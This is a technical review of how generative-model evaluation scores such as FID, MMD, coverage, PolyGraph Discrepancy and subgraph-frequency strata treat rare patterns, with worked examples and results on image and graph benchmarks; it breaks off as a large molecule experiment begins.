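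The benchmark by Vashist and colleagues includes two generators fine-tuned to lower FID. Both reached an FID of 0.39, better than the 0.85 that 50,000 real images get against the full training set. On a Fréchet distance that uses features from DINOv2, a network trained without class labels, one generator improved from 111 to 68 and the other worsened from 80 to 124. Fine-tuning had also cut the second generator's sampling from 99 steps to one, which may explain some of the decline. A very low FID therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning improved a generator or damaged it.

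Berthet and colleagues propose MIND partly so that matching the mean and covariance is no longer enough to score zero. It projects the features onto many random directions, computes a Wasserstein distance along each, and averages the results. But MIND probably still discounts rare clusters. A cluster 5 units away in 2,048 dimensions is typically only about 0.1 units away along a random direction, where it overlaps almost completely with the ordinary images. Missing the cluster therefore mostly shifts the mean along that direction, and the square of that shift again falls as ε².

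### Two missing classes out of ten

The same paper by Chen contains the best evidence in FID's favour. It compares the power of many scores, meaning how often a test using each score correctly concludes that two samples come from different distributions. Each trial used 200 real images per sample, with Inception features compressed to 128 dimensions. To set the threshold for each score, Chen shuffled the labels "real" and "altered" hundreds of times and recorded how large the score became by chance.

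| Change to the second sample (CIFAR-10) | FID | KID | MIND | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 classes missing | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| All images 5% closer to the average | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.97 |

FID had the highest power of the eight scores compared when classes were missing. On Tiny ImageNet, with 100 of 200 classes gone, it again had the highest power, 0.94. This makes sense because deleting a whole class removes images that lie in a particular direction from the average, which shifts the mean and covariance along that direction.

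These are large losses, a fifth of the data in one test and half in the other, and no test in the paper removes a rare class. If a class with 1% of the data lay as far from the rest as a CIFAR-10 class does, losing it would probably leave a difference about 200 times smaller than losing two classes with 10% each. Chance differences in FID are inversely proportional to sample size. Vashist and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern, with real images scoring 4.13, 1.37 and 0.85 for samples of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000. Reaching the same power would therefore take around 40,000 images per sample instead of 200. For a class with 0.5% of the data it would take about 160,000, three times as many as evaluators usually generate.

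FID did worse in a test with smaller shares. Berthet and colleagues mixed celebrity portraits into ImageNet photographs at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10%, and checked how often each score put the five mixtures in the right order. FID is symmetric, so adding a foreign 1% to one sample has the same effect on the score as omitting that 1% from the other. With 5,000 images or more, FID made more ordering errors than MIND or MMD. This result probably differs from Chen's because Chen compressed the features to 128, whereas a full covariance matrix over 2,048 features is very noisy at these sample sizes.

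ZID, in the last column of the table, is Chen's own score. It measures the similarity of every pair of images in three ways, using a wide Gaussian kernel, a narrow one, and a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours. For each measure, it sums the similarities among the real images and, separately, those among the generated ones. It then computes two numbers. The first combines the two sums, and with a Gaussian kernel it amounts to the unbiased squared MMD. The second is the difference between the sums, which shows whether the generated images are more bunched together than the real ones. ZID expresses all six numbers relative to what randomly shuffling the real and generated labels would give, and merges them so that one large value is enough to raise the total. Further shuffling gives a p-value.

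The noise images scored 17.2 on ZID and the held-out photographs scored 0.86. None of 499 shuffles of the labels gave a value as large as 17.2. The difference between the sums also adds information that FID lacks, since a generator with too little variety and one with too much can have the same FID. But ZID was slightly less sensitive than FID to missing classes, and Chen's experiments do not show how it handles rare classes.

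### What the features register

The distance D in the toy example depends on the network that supplies the features. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed that Inception's features closely follow ImageNet's class list. Only one linear layer separates these features from the class scores. In generated images of human faces, the regions with the most influence on FID were mostly outside the face, on things like bow ties and seat belts, which have ImageNet classes while faces do not.

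They then tested how far they could lower FID by changing only which images they selected. They drew 50,000 images from 250,000 generated by StyleGAN2, using sampling weights chosen to minimise FID. FID fell by 42% to 72% across five datasets, with no clear visible improvement in the images. A Fréchet distance computed on features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, fell by only 4% to 11%.

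A rare object with its own ImageNet class may form a clearly separate cluster, while a rare facial trait may hardly change FID's features. The selection changed only how often each picture appeared, so a large part of the original FID came from wrong frequencies, summed over many ImageNet-like attributes. A generator with small frequency errors on hundreds of patterns can therefore have a noticeable FID, even though none of those errors would be noticeable alone.

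Two years later Jayasumana and colleagues replaced both parts of FID. Their score, CMMD, is a squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel on CLIP features, multiplied by 1,000 for readability. In one test they moved the four components of a Gaussian mixture apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at zero, while MMD rose at each step. They also compared a full version of Muse, a text-to-image generator, with one that stopped refining its images early. Human raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons. Lower is better on both scores, and FID was lower for the early-stopped version (18.42 against 21.40), while CMMD was lower for the full version (0.721 against 0.951).

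CMMD is clearly better for measuring visible quality, but the ε² rule still applies to it. Omitting a pattern with 0.5% support adds at most 0.05 to the score, less than a quarter of the gap between the two Muse versions. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) notes that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice.

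### Seed-to-seed variation

To be detectable, the penalty for a missing rare cluster also has to exceed the variation in FID caused by randomness in training and sampling. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured this variation in *The FID Lottery* using SiT, a family of image generators closely related to diffusion models. They trained the same model 25 times on ImageNet with different random seeds, then generated ten sets of images from each trained model.

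The mean FID was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.137 across new sets of images from the same trained copy and 0.438 across retrained copies. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69 with no change in method. Published error bars usually cover only the sampling variation, since evaluators resample from one trained model.

Most published scores use guidance, which strengthens the influence of the class label during sampling. With guidance tuned separately for every score, the mean FID fell to 7.42 and the standard deviations to 0.050 for retraining and 0.027 for resampling. Without guidance, the spread from retraining stayed near 1% to 2% of the score for four model sizes and for training runs of up to two million steps. Dufour and colleagues advise treating gaps below about 2% as inconclusive. They studied one model family on one dataset, so this threshold may differ for other generators.

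Losing one ImageNet class raises FID by about 0.01 by the estimate above, which is a fifth of the standard deviation across retrained models with guidance. Detecting a gap that small between two training recipes at two standard errors would require training about 200 copies of each. Much larger distortions can also fall within the 2% band. At an FID of 7.42 the band is 0.15 wide, and judging by the reweighting experiment, a generator could move about 5% of its images from 900 classes to the other 100 without exceeding it. At the unguided FID of 34.74 the band is 0.69, so even doubling the share of the 100 classes, which raises FID by 0.56, would be inconclusive.

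This comparison simplifies by treating the penalty as a fixed amount added to a generator's existing score. If the generator's mean is already off by a vector m, and omitting the cluster shifts it by a further vector d, the mean term becomes ‖m‖² + 2m·d + ‖d‖². The cross term 2m·d can be positive or negative, and for a small d it can be larger in magnitude than ‖d‖². Omitting a rare cluster can therefore slightly improve the FID of an imperfect generator when the shift offsets an existing error.

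Tuning guidance by FID may make omissions more likely. Chen generated images of six ImageNet classes with DiT, another widely used generator, at four guidance strengths. In every class, FID was lowest at the second weakest setting, where the generated images were already significantly less varied than the real ones, as measured by ZID.

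## Scores for coverage and classifier-based scores

MMD and FID penalise a missing pattern roughly in proportion to the square of its share of the data. Not all scores do. Coverage scores measure how much of the reference sample the generator reaches, and classifier-based scores use a classifier trained to tell generated examples from real ones. If one of these scores penalised the loss of a rare pattern heavily enough, evaluators could switch to it and still rank generators by a single number.

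### Precision, recall, density and coverage

FID combines image quality and variety in one number, so a generator of flawless but repetitive portraits can score the same as a generator of varied but blurry ones. In 2018 Sajjadi and colleagues proposed measuring the two separately, with precision as the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real data and recall as the share of real images that fall within the range of the generator.

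Evaluators have to estimate both ranges from samples, and most use a method that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published in 2019. The evaluator draws a ball around each real image in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest other real image, where k is a small number such as 3 or 5. The balls are therefore larger where real images are sparse. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall in at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

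Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian. Precision and recall should both have been 1, but they were 0.68 and 0.67. Outliers also cause problems because an isolated image is far from its neighbours and so gets a huge ball. When Naeem and colleagues added the oddest outputs of StyleGAN, an image generator, to its other outputs, recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms. A few strange images can therefore make recall count real images as covered even when the generator produces nothing like them.

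Their alternatives, density and coverage, use only balls around real images. For density, the evaluator counts how many balls contain each generated image, divides by k and averages. A perfect generator has an average density of 1, but density has no upper limit, so a few images in crowded regions can make up for bad ones elsewhere. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

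Even a perfect generator has an expected coverage slightly below 1. A real image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, among real and generated images together, are all real. When there are equal numbers of real and generated images from the same distribution, each neighbour is real about half the time, so the chance that all k are real is about 1/2ᵏ. At k = 5, the value that Naeem and colleagues recommend, expected coverage is 0.969.

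### The cost of omitting a pattern

Suppose a generator is perfect except that it omits a pattern with share ε, and the images with that pattern form their own cluster in feature space. If the reference sample contains more than k of these images, their k-nearest-neighbour balls stay inside the cluster, where no generated image lands. Coverage at k = 5 then falls by about 0.9ε. The missing cluster lowers it by nearly ε, but coverage of the other images rises slightly because the generator produces slightly more of them.

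A generator can avoid even this penalty if the cluster it misses is smaller. In the invented sample, each of the 5 molecules with the unusual ring system has only four neighbours of its own kind, so at k = 5 its ball extends to an ordinary molecule. About half the time, a generated ordinary molecule is closer than that one, and coverage counts the ring system as covered although the generator never produced it.

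Under-production is harder to detect than omission. By the same neighbour argument, a generator that produces a well-populated cluster at half the correct rate still covers 87% of its balls, and at a fifth of the rate about 60%. Recall is less sensitive to under-production than coverage. Naeem and colleagues took ten equal clusters and gradually reduced the generated share of nine of them at the same time. Recall did not reflect the loss until the tenth cluster held 90% of the generated sample, whereas coverage fell gradually.

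Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, address under-production by counting the generated images in the ball around each real image. They divide each count by k, cap it at 1 and average over the balls, then rescale the result so that a sample with a share x of bad images scores 1 − x. This score is much easier to interpret than plain coverage, but by the neighbour argument, omitting a pattern with share ε still lowers it by only about ε, or 0.01 for a 1% pattern.

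Salvy and colleagues were responding to *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025), which ran six pairs of such scores through 14 kinds of simple test. Every pair failed many of them. One test removes nine of ten clusters, and another hides a difference in one dimension among many identical ones. None of the removed clusters is rare. Räisä and colleagues also ask that scores stabilize by 1,000 real examples, which is reasonable for most datasets but leaves only five examples of a pattern with 0.5% support.

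Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are also useful for comparison. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here that event is "contains the pattern", which has probability ε in the real data and 0 in the generated data, so the total variation is ε. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average information, in bits, that one example gives about whether it is real or generated, when both are equally likely. A share ε/2 of such examples contain the pattern, and each of these is certain to be real, which gives one bit. The other examples give almost no information, so the divergence is about ε/2. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is about √(ε/2).

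| Score | Change when the pattern is missing | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD | at most 2ε² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| MMD | at most 1.4ε | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| Coverage, k = 5 | about 0.9ε | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| Total variation | ε | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | about √(ε/2) | 0.23 | 0.071 | 0.022 |

Part of the difference is only in the units, since taking the square root of squared MMD makes its penalty proportional to ε. This doesn't change any ranking, and it magnifies chance differences along with real ones. Coverage's more substantial advantage is that its balls adapt to the local spacing, so a tight cluster only slightly apart from the rest counts in full, whereas a kernel gives a smaller penalty for missing a pattern that resembles ordinary examples.

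Coverage weights every real image equally, so a generator that omits a 1% pattern can make up the loss by covering another 1% of the real images elsewhere. Coverage also saturates for strong generators. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored six sizes of the image generator EDM-2 on ImageNet. Coverage was 0.95 for the smallest and 0.97 for each of the other five. A perfect generator also gets about 0.97 at k = 5.

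### PolyGraph Discrepancy

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the most sensitive to the omission of a rare pattern, but there is no direct way to compute it for graphs. PolyGraph Discrepancy (PGD), which Krimmel and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, estimates it with a classifier.

The evaluator chooses a descriptor and splits the real and the generated graphs into halves. On one half of each, a classifier learns to give every graph a probability D of being real. On the held-out halves, the evaluator computes

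1 + ½ · (average of log₂ D over real graphs) + ½ · (average of log₂(1 − D) over generated graphs)

A classifier that always predicts a probability of one half scores 0, and one that is always right and certain scores 1. No classifier's expected score can exceed the true Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a better classifier only brings the estimate closer to it. PGD sets negative scores to zero and takes the square root. The classifier is TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of numbers that needs no tuning.

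Krimmel and colleagues repeat this for six descriptors: degrees, clustering coefficients, the Laplacian spectrum, four-node orbit counts, five-node orbit counts, and the features of an untrained graph network. Each descriptor discards information, so each gives a lower bound on the same distance, and the highest bound is the closest. They choose the descriptor with the highest bound by cross-validation on the fitting halves, so the held-out graphs don't affect the choice. Taking the highest also prevents a fault from being missed because one descriptor can't detect it. Lobster graphs, for example, are trees that stay close to a central path, so they contain no triangles. For ESGG, a generator that grows graphs by local expansion, the clustering subscore on lobsters was therefore 0, while five-node orbit counts gave 70.6 out of 100.

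To test whether PGD tracks quality, Krimmel and colleagues trained six versions of DiGress, a diffusion model for graphs, to generate planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. The versions used 15 to 90 denoising steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of generated graphs that were valid, unique and new rose from 0% to 51%, and PGD fell from 100 to 69. The correlation between PGD and validity was 0.99, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for the MMD scores. During training on three datasets, PGD's rank correlation with training time was between 0.77 and 0.94, while degree MMD's was 0.68, 0.11 and −0.13. On deliberately damaged real graphs, PGD did only about as well as MMD.

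The next table gives results for four generators, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is better. AutoGraph generates each graph as a sequence. In the last column, one classifier receives all the descriptors at once.

| Dataset | Generator | Valid, unique and new | PGD, best descriptor | PGD, all descriptors together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar | AutoGraph | 85.7% | 34.1 | 46.2 |
| Planar | DiGress | 79.6% | 46.7 | 55.7 |
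| Planar | GRAN | 3.1% | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Planar | ESGG | 93.9% | 47.7 | 53.7 |
| Lobster | AutoGraph | 82.6% | 16.6 | 34.7 |
| Lobster | DiGress | 91.8% | 4.0 | 47.6 |
| Lobster | GRAN | 42.9% | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| Lobster | ESGG | 70.9% | 70.6 | 71.0 |

GRAN's planar graphs are clear evidence in favour of PGD. GRAN scored better than DiGress on unbiased MMD for degrees, clustering and orbits, although almost none of GRAN's graphs were valid, unique and new.

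On lobster graphs, DiGress had a PGD of 4.0 with the best single descriptor, which is what an otherwise perfect generator would get for omitting a pattern with about 0.3% support. With all the descriptors combined, its score was 47.6, equivalent to omitting a pattern found in nearly 40% of the graphs, and it fell behind AutoGraph. Krimmel and colleagues still recommend the best single descriptor because it shows where the generator goes wrong. For ranking generators, the combined score seems the better choice, since both scores are lower bounds and the combined one is much higher.

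The 7-point penalty for omitting a 1% pattern also depends on the rest of the generator being nearly perfect. If the contributions to the divergence add, the same omission raises AutoGraph's planar score from 34.1 to about 34.8, an increase smaller than the reported standard deviation of 1.7. PGD sets negative values to zero, so if the classifier loses more by overfitting than it gains from the rare pattern, the score is exactly 0, the same as a perfect generator's.

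The descriptor also has to register the pattern. For molecules, Krimmel and colleagues use other descriptors, including a fingerprint that sorts substructures into only 128 slots, so a rare one is likely to share its slot with common ones. The test molecules in MOSES, a molecule benchmark, have core ring frameworks held out from the training set. If the two sets share no frameworks, the true distance between them is 100, but PGD was 21, which gives a rough idea of how much such descriptors lose. Krimmel and colleagues also discard chemically invalid molecules before scoring, so the comparison leaves out any ring system that the generator builds invalidly.

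PGD also needs several hundred graphs, according to Krimmel and colleagues, who found that scores mostly settle beyond about 256. On a protein benchmark with 92 test graphs, AutoGraph's PGD was 57.3 with a standard deviation of 11.5.

In *Beyond Local Descriptors*, Moumiavnd Fard and Bagherpour (2026) argue that classifier-based scores vary too much to be used where data are scarce. They trained a classifier to separate two samples of 30 graphs each, both drawn from the same random-graph model, and computed its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random graph from one sample above a random graph from the other. Over ten trials the AUC averaged 0.502, with a maximum of 0.63 and a variance of 0.0054, which they attribute to overfitting.

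The experiment does not show that. A classifier guessing at random on 30 graphs of each kind would have an AUC with a standard deviation of about 0.075, close to their 0.073, and a maximum of 0.63 in ten trials is also unremarkable. They also did not compute PGD, which uses the classifier's probabilities and sets results worse than guessing to zero. Their conclusion about 30 graphs is still right, but Krimmel and colleagues had already set the minimum number of graphs much higher. They do not appear to have published a reply.

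Moumiavnd Fard and Bagherpour argue more convincingly that a classifier misses any difference its descriptors don't capture. Their example is a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles, which a standard graph network cannot tell apart. Clustering coefficients distinguish them easily, so using several descriptors helps, but no fixed list will cover every rare pattern.

### The image retrieval score

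Dombrowski and colleagues measure the variety of generated images by finding the most similar training image in feature space for each one and marking it as retrieved. The raw score is the share of training images retrieved at least once.

That share depends on how many images the generator produces. Even a generator that picked training images uniformly at random would repeat some, and after as many draws as there are training images it would have reached only about 63% of them. To correct for this, Dombrowski and colleagues take the number m of different training images that n generated images retrieve, and estimate the pool size for which m different images would be the most likely result of n uniform random draws. The image retrieval score (IRS) is this estimated pool size divided by the size of the training set.

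Real photographs do not retrieve every training image either, because the features favour some images over others. The adjusted score is therefore the ratio of the generated images' IRS to that of held-out real images. When classes were removed from a set of real ImageNet images, the adjusted score fell almost linearly with the number of classes left. Recall saturated at about 0.8, and coverage greatly overestimated variety when few classes remained.

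Their best-known finding is that no current generator exceeded 77% of the diversity of its training data. That figure is correct for class-conditional ImageNet, measured with 50,000 generated images and the features of a network called SwAV. EDM-2-XL, the second-largest EDM-2 model, scored 0.77. The largest scored 0.75 and the smallest 0.46, although their FIDs differed by only 0.9. Other generators scored between 0.16 and 0.64. In class-conditional generation, the evaluator requests every class by name, so most of the shortfall must come from missing variety within classes. Without class labels, no model exceeded 0.38.

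The paper concludes that the best model "only properly learned 77% of the data", regardless of how many images it generates. This goes too far, because the estimate assumes that the generator draws evenly from its pool. With 50,000 generated images and a training set of well over a million, the result depends almost entirely on how often two generated images retrieve the same training image. A generator that could reach every training image, but reached half of them 3.4 times as often as the rest, would also score about 77%. Some of the missing 23% may therefore be images that the generator produces too rarely, rather than never.

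The adjusted score is also not really a percentage of training data covered, because it can exceed 100%. The generator that Dombrowski and colleagues built to improve diversity scored 1.51 on a set of faces and 1.08 on chest X-rays. Their model receives features of the training images as input, so its outputs are presumably closer to those images than new photographs are. A program that returned every training image once would score even higher, so IRS cannot distinguish wide coverage from copying.

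If a model never generated a pattern found in 1% of training images, its IRS would fall by about one point, because those images would not be retrieved. This drop is smaller than the two-point gap between the two largest EDM-2 models.

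## Scoring graphs by how frequent each substructure is

Coverage and classifier scores pool all patterns, so a generator can make up for losing a rare one by doing better elsewhere. Scoring frequent and rare patterns separately avoids this. In May 2026 Yamada and Sugiyama proposed a protocol that does this for graphs. They wanted to test whether their language models learn how graphs are built or only repeat training examples, so they used the training set as the reference sample.

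### Listing the frequent subgraphs

Yamada and Sugiyama first list every connected subgraph, with its node and edge labels, that occurs in at least 10% of the training graphs. They use an algorithm that Yan and Han introduced in *gSpan* (2002), because a direct search would take far too long. A molecule of 30 atoms can contain many thousands of connected subgraphs, and checking whether one graph contains another is slow.

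gSpan relies on the fact that support can only fall as a pattern grows, because every graph that contains a pattern also contains all of its parts. It starts from single edges that reach the threshold and adds one edge at a time. When a pattern's support drops below 10%, gSpan abandons it, along with everything it could have grown into.

The search can reach the same ring from each of its atoms and in both directions. To recognize these duplicates, gSpan writes each pattern as a sequence. It walks through the pattern depth-first, going as far as possible before turning back, and records each edge with its label and the labels of its two ends. A pattern allows many such walks, so gSpan keeps the sequence that comes first in a fixed order, called the minimum DFS (depth-first search) code. Two patterns are identical exactly when their minimum codes are, so the search can drop any branch whose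 code is not the minimum. On a set of chemical compounds with a 6.5% threshold, gSpan took 10 seconds and an earlier algorithm, FSG, took 10 minutes.

Under these settings, only the ring would qualify for the list out of the three patterns in the invented sample. Yamada and Sugiyama also cap patterns at eight nodes, so a benzene ring can be included but two fused benzene rings, which have ten atoms, cannot.

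The patterns also overlap. If a chain of seven atoms and its first six atoms occur in exactly the same molecules, both are on the list, and a generator that loses one probably loses the other. *cgSpan* (2021) mines only closed patterns, those not contained in a larger pattern with the same support. Yamada and Sugiyama keep every frequent pattern, so one missing fragment can count several times in their scores.

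### Three scores for each stratum

The next step is to sort the training patterns by support and split them into a head (the top 10%), a torso (the middle 80%) and a tail (the bottom 10%). The split is only approximate in small datasets, probably because many patterns have the same support. On MUTAG, which has 188 graphs, the head has 70 patterns, the torso 440 and the tail 124.

Yamada and Sugiyama then run gSpan on the generated graphs with the same settings, which gives a second list. They divide the support s(g) of each training pattern by the sum of all the supports to get its share, p(g). The generated list gives shares q(g) in the same way. Three scores compare the two lists:

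- Missing mass is the sum of p(g) over the training patterns that are absent from the generated list.
- Spearman's rank correlation covers the n patterns on both lists. If d is the difference between a pattern's ranks on the two lists, and no supports are tied, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). It equals 1 when both lists have the same order.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½Σ p ln(p/m) + ½Σ q ln(q/m), where m is the average of p and q. With natural logarithms its maximum is ln 2, about 0.693.

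Within a single stratum, the shares add up to 1. A pattern counts as "absent" if its frequency in the generated graphs is below the threshold, so a pattern that occurs in 9% of them still counts as absent.

Suppose the training list has ten patterns:

| Pattern | Stratum | Support in training graphs | Support in generated graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Head | 90% | 94% |
| B | Torso | 70% | 70% |
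| C | Torso | 60% | 62% |
| D | Torso | 50% | 50% |
| E | Torso | 40% | 42% |
| F | Torso | 30% | 30% |
| G | Torso | 24% | 26% |
| H | Torso | 14% | 12% |
| I | Torso | 12% | 14% |
| J | Tail | 10% | 9%, so not on the list |

The training supports add up to 400, and J contributes 10, so the missing mass over the whole list is 2.5%. It is 0% in the head and torso and 100% in the tail, where J is the only substructure.

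Among the nine patterns on both lists, only H and I swap places, each moving by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/720, or 0.983. J does not affect this number. Yamada and Sugiyama also compute a variant that ranks missing patterns with a support of zero, which raises ρ to 0.988 here because J comes last on both lists. The divergence over the whole list is about 0.009, just over 1% of the maximum, and nearly all of it comes from J.

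So the whole-list scores suggest an excellent generator, and only the tail's missing mass shows that something is wrong. However, J counts as missing even though its drop from 10% to 9% is small and could easily be chance.

### What a copyist would score

Yamada and Sugiyama need a baseline to interpret these scores, as O'Bray and colleagues did for MMD. They use a bootstrap baseline, which is the score of a program that only copies training graphs. They draw 1,024 training graphs at random with replacement, run gSpan on them and score them as if a model had generated them. They repeat this ten times and check where the trained model's score falls among the ten results. A score inside that range is not evidence of learning, because the model has done no better than copying would.

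Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, made a similar comparison for images. A program that returned training images got an FID of 5.63 against held-out test images, while the generator they trained got 38.6. They proposed that a useful model should beat this program, but explained that few scores make that possible. A score that needs only m samples cannot reliably distinguish a good generator from a program that stores about m² of that generator's outputs and replays them, because m draws from so large a store will rarely include a repeat.

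With 1,024 samples, m² is about a million. The small benchmarks have at most a few thousand graphs, so a program that copied from them would return repeats. The molecule collection that Yamada and Sugiyama also use has 3.1 million distinct training sequences, so a program that copied from it would usually return 1,024 different molecules. The model they trained on this collection also returned 1,024 different molecules, so we can't tell from the lack of repeats whether it copied.

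They also support the baseline by proving that agreement on a single bounded statistic cannot distinguish copying from learning. Let f be such a statistic, for example 1 if a graph contains a certain ring and 0 otherwise, so that the average of f is the ring's support. If the total variation between two distributions of graphs is t, their averages of f differ by at most 2t times the largest absolute value of f. A model very close to the training distribution therefore gets almost the same average as a model that copies the training graphs, even if some of the first model's graphs are new.

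The conclusion is right for subgraph statistics, but the proof only covers models that stay extremely close to the training data. It guarantees that the two averages agree within one percentage point only if t is below 0.005. At that threshold, even the model that has supposedly learned must mostly copy training graphs, with fewer than 1 in 200 of its graphs being new.

The proof is hardly needed for subgraph statistics, since a generator that copies its training set and one that produces only new molecules can both include a ring in 60% of their outputs. But the claim cannot hold for every bounded statistic, because whether a graph is in the training set is also a yes-or-no statistic, and it distinguishes the two generators.

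### Five small benchmarks

Yamada and Sugiyama trained separate models on five small collections of graphs. MUTAG, PTC_MR and NCI1 contain chemical compounds, and ENZYMES and PROTEINS contain protein structures. The models use the architecture of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, and have about 132 million parameters. They take in and generate each graph as its minimum DFS code, the same kind of sequence that gSpan uses, with one symbol per edge. Each model generated 1,024 graphs.

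The table compares the models with the copyist on the whole list of patterns. The bootstrap correlation is the median of the resampled scores.

| Benchmark | Training graphs | Generated graphs that copy a training graph | Rank correlation, model | Rank correlation, bootstrap | Divergence, model | Divergence, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 82.8% | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
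| PTC_MR | 344 | 98.3% | 0.950 | 0.973 | 0.063 | 0.022 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 97.5% | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 89.1% | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 100% | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The model's correlations are 0.95 to 0.99, but the copying baseline does as well or better on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, PROTEINS, the model leads by only 0.005. Most of the generated graphs are copies, so Yamada and Sugiyama attribute the high correlations largely to copying.

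Their data also contain some evidence that copying is not the whole explanation, even on the smallest benchmark. By step 2,400 of training on MUTAG, the correlation had climbed from 0.18 to 0.89, but only 18% of the generated graphs were copies. Most of the copying came later, although Yamada and Sugiyama describe the two as rising in lockstep. How the model samples also matters. Normally it chose from the 50 most likely next symbols, narrowed to the likeliest ones that together held 95% of the probability. When they kept the limit of 50 but dropped the 95% rule, copies fell to 47.7% and the correlation was 0.989, about the same as the copyist's.

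The sampling rule can also greatly lower the score. The same MUTAG model had a correlation of only 0.639 at a higher temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely symbols more often. Yamada and Sugiyama note in a conference abstract, *Evaluation of Distributional Matching of Substructures in Language-Model-Based Graph Generation*, that restricting the choice of symbols encourages copying, because it pushes the model towards high-probability sequences. A comparison of two generators is therefore informative only if both use comparable sampling rules.

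### MMD without labels

The usual MMD scores were also excellent, with none above 0.00052 on the four standard descriptors across the five benchmarks. These descriptors ignore labels. To show what they miss as a result, Yamada and Sugiyama include an MMD with the Weisfeiler–Lehman (WL) kernel, which uses labels. Each node starts with its own label, such as "carbon", and in each round gets a new label that combines its current one with those of its neighbours. After a few rounds, the label describes the node's surroundings. The kernel compares how often each label occurs in two graphs.

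Yamada and Sugiyama scored three other generators. DGMG is an early neural model that builds a graph through a series of small decisions. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

| Generator | Degree MMD | Orbit MMD | WL MMD, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRNN | 0.00011 | 0.00008 | 0.753 |
| DGMG | 0.00256 | 0.00295 | 0.770 |
| DiGress | 0.00207 | 0.01652 | 0.026 |
| Language model | 0.00016 | 0.00023 | below 0.001 |

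GraphRNN has the best degree and orbit scores of the four models, ahead of even the language model, whose output consists mostly of real training graphs. But it does very badly on the labelled score. Yamada and Sugiyama put the gap at about a hundredfold, while in the table GraphRNN's score is 29 times that of DiGress and more than 750 times that of the language model.

GraphRNN generates no labels. You et al. designed it to produce nodes and edges, and left graphs with node features to an extension. Its molecules have no atom types, so they share no labelled patterns with the training data on four of the five benchmarks. The table is therefore an unfair test of how well GraphRNN learned, but it is a good test of the scores. GraphRNN ranks first on two of the standard graph scores, although a chemist would have no use for a molecule without atom types.

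O'Bray and colleagues had already limited their study of MMD to structure, which they called a necessary first step before scoring structure and attributes together. Molecules have to be scored on both. The WL score still doesn't solve the problem of rare patterns, because it is an MMD, and its penalty for a missing pattern scales with the square of that pattern's share.

### Missing patterns in the tail

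Scoring the same language models by stratum gives different results. The figures below are averages over five samples of 1,024 graphs from each trained model.

| Benchmark | Missing mass, head | Missing mass, torso | Missing mass, tail | Rank correlation, head | Rank correlation, torso | Rank correlation, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0% | 0.3% | 13.5% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| PTC_MR | 0% | 0.8% | 22.0% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
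| ENZYMES | 0% | 0.1% | 13.2% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| PROTEINS | 0% | 0.2% | 15.9% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| NCI1 | 0% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

In the head and torso, the models reproduce nearly every pattern, in nearly the right order. In the tail, they miss many patterns and get the order of the rest only loosely right. Yamada and Sugiyama interpret this as a frequency-dependent generalization gap, in which the models concentrate on frequent patterns and systematically under-represent rare ones. The tail results vary a lot between samples from the same model, with standard deviations of 6 to 15 percentage points for missing mass. The published bootstrap scores cover the whole list, so they do not show how much of the tail a model that only copied its training data would miss.

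The result does not depend on the minimum DFS code. Yamada and Sugiyama trained the models again on a second format, in which a graph is a series of actions such as "add a node" and "add an edge". With this format, the missing mass was 15% to 39% in the tail and at most 4% outside it.

The deficit also appears outside language models. DiGress copied at most 2% of its graphs from the training data and also kept the whole head on all five benchmarks, but it lost 25% to 72% of the tail. On NCI1, its whole-list correlation was still 0.931 with almost no copying, even though it missed 61% of the tail's mass.

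### 3.75 million molecules

A large language model can memorise a few hundred graphs, so Yamada and Sugiyama repeated the experiment on PCQM4Mv2, a collection of 3.75 million molecules with 14 atoms on average. The collection comes from *OGB-LSC* (2021), a set of large graph challenges, where the task is to predict a quantum-chemical property from the arrangement of atoms and bonds. The language model again had 132 million parameters and generated 1,024 molecules. The reference samples were five random sets of 10,000 training molecules.

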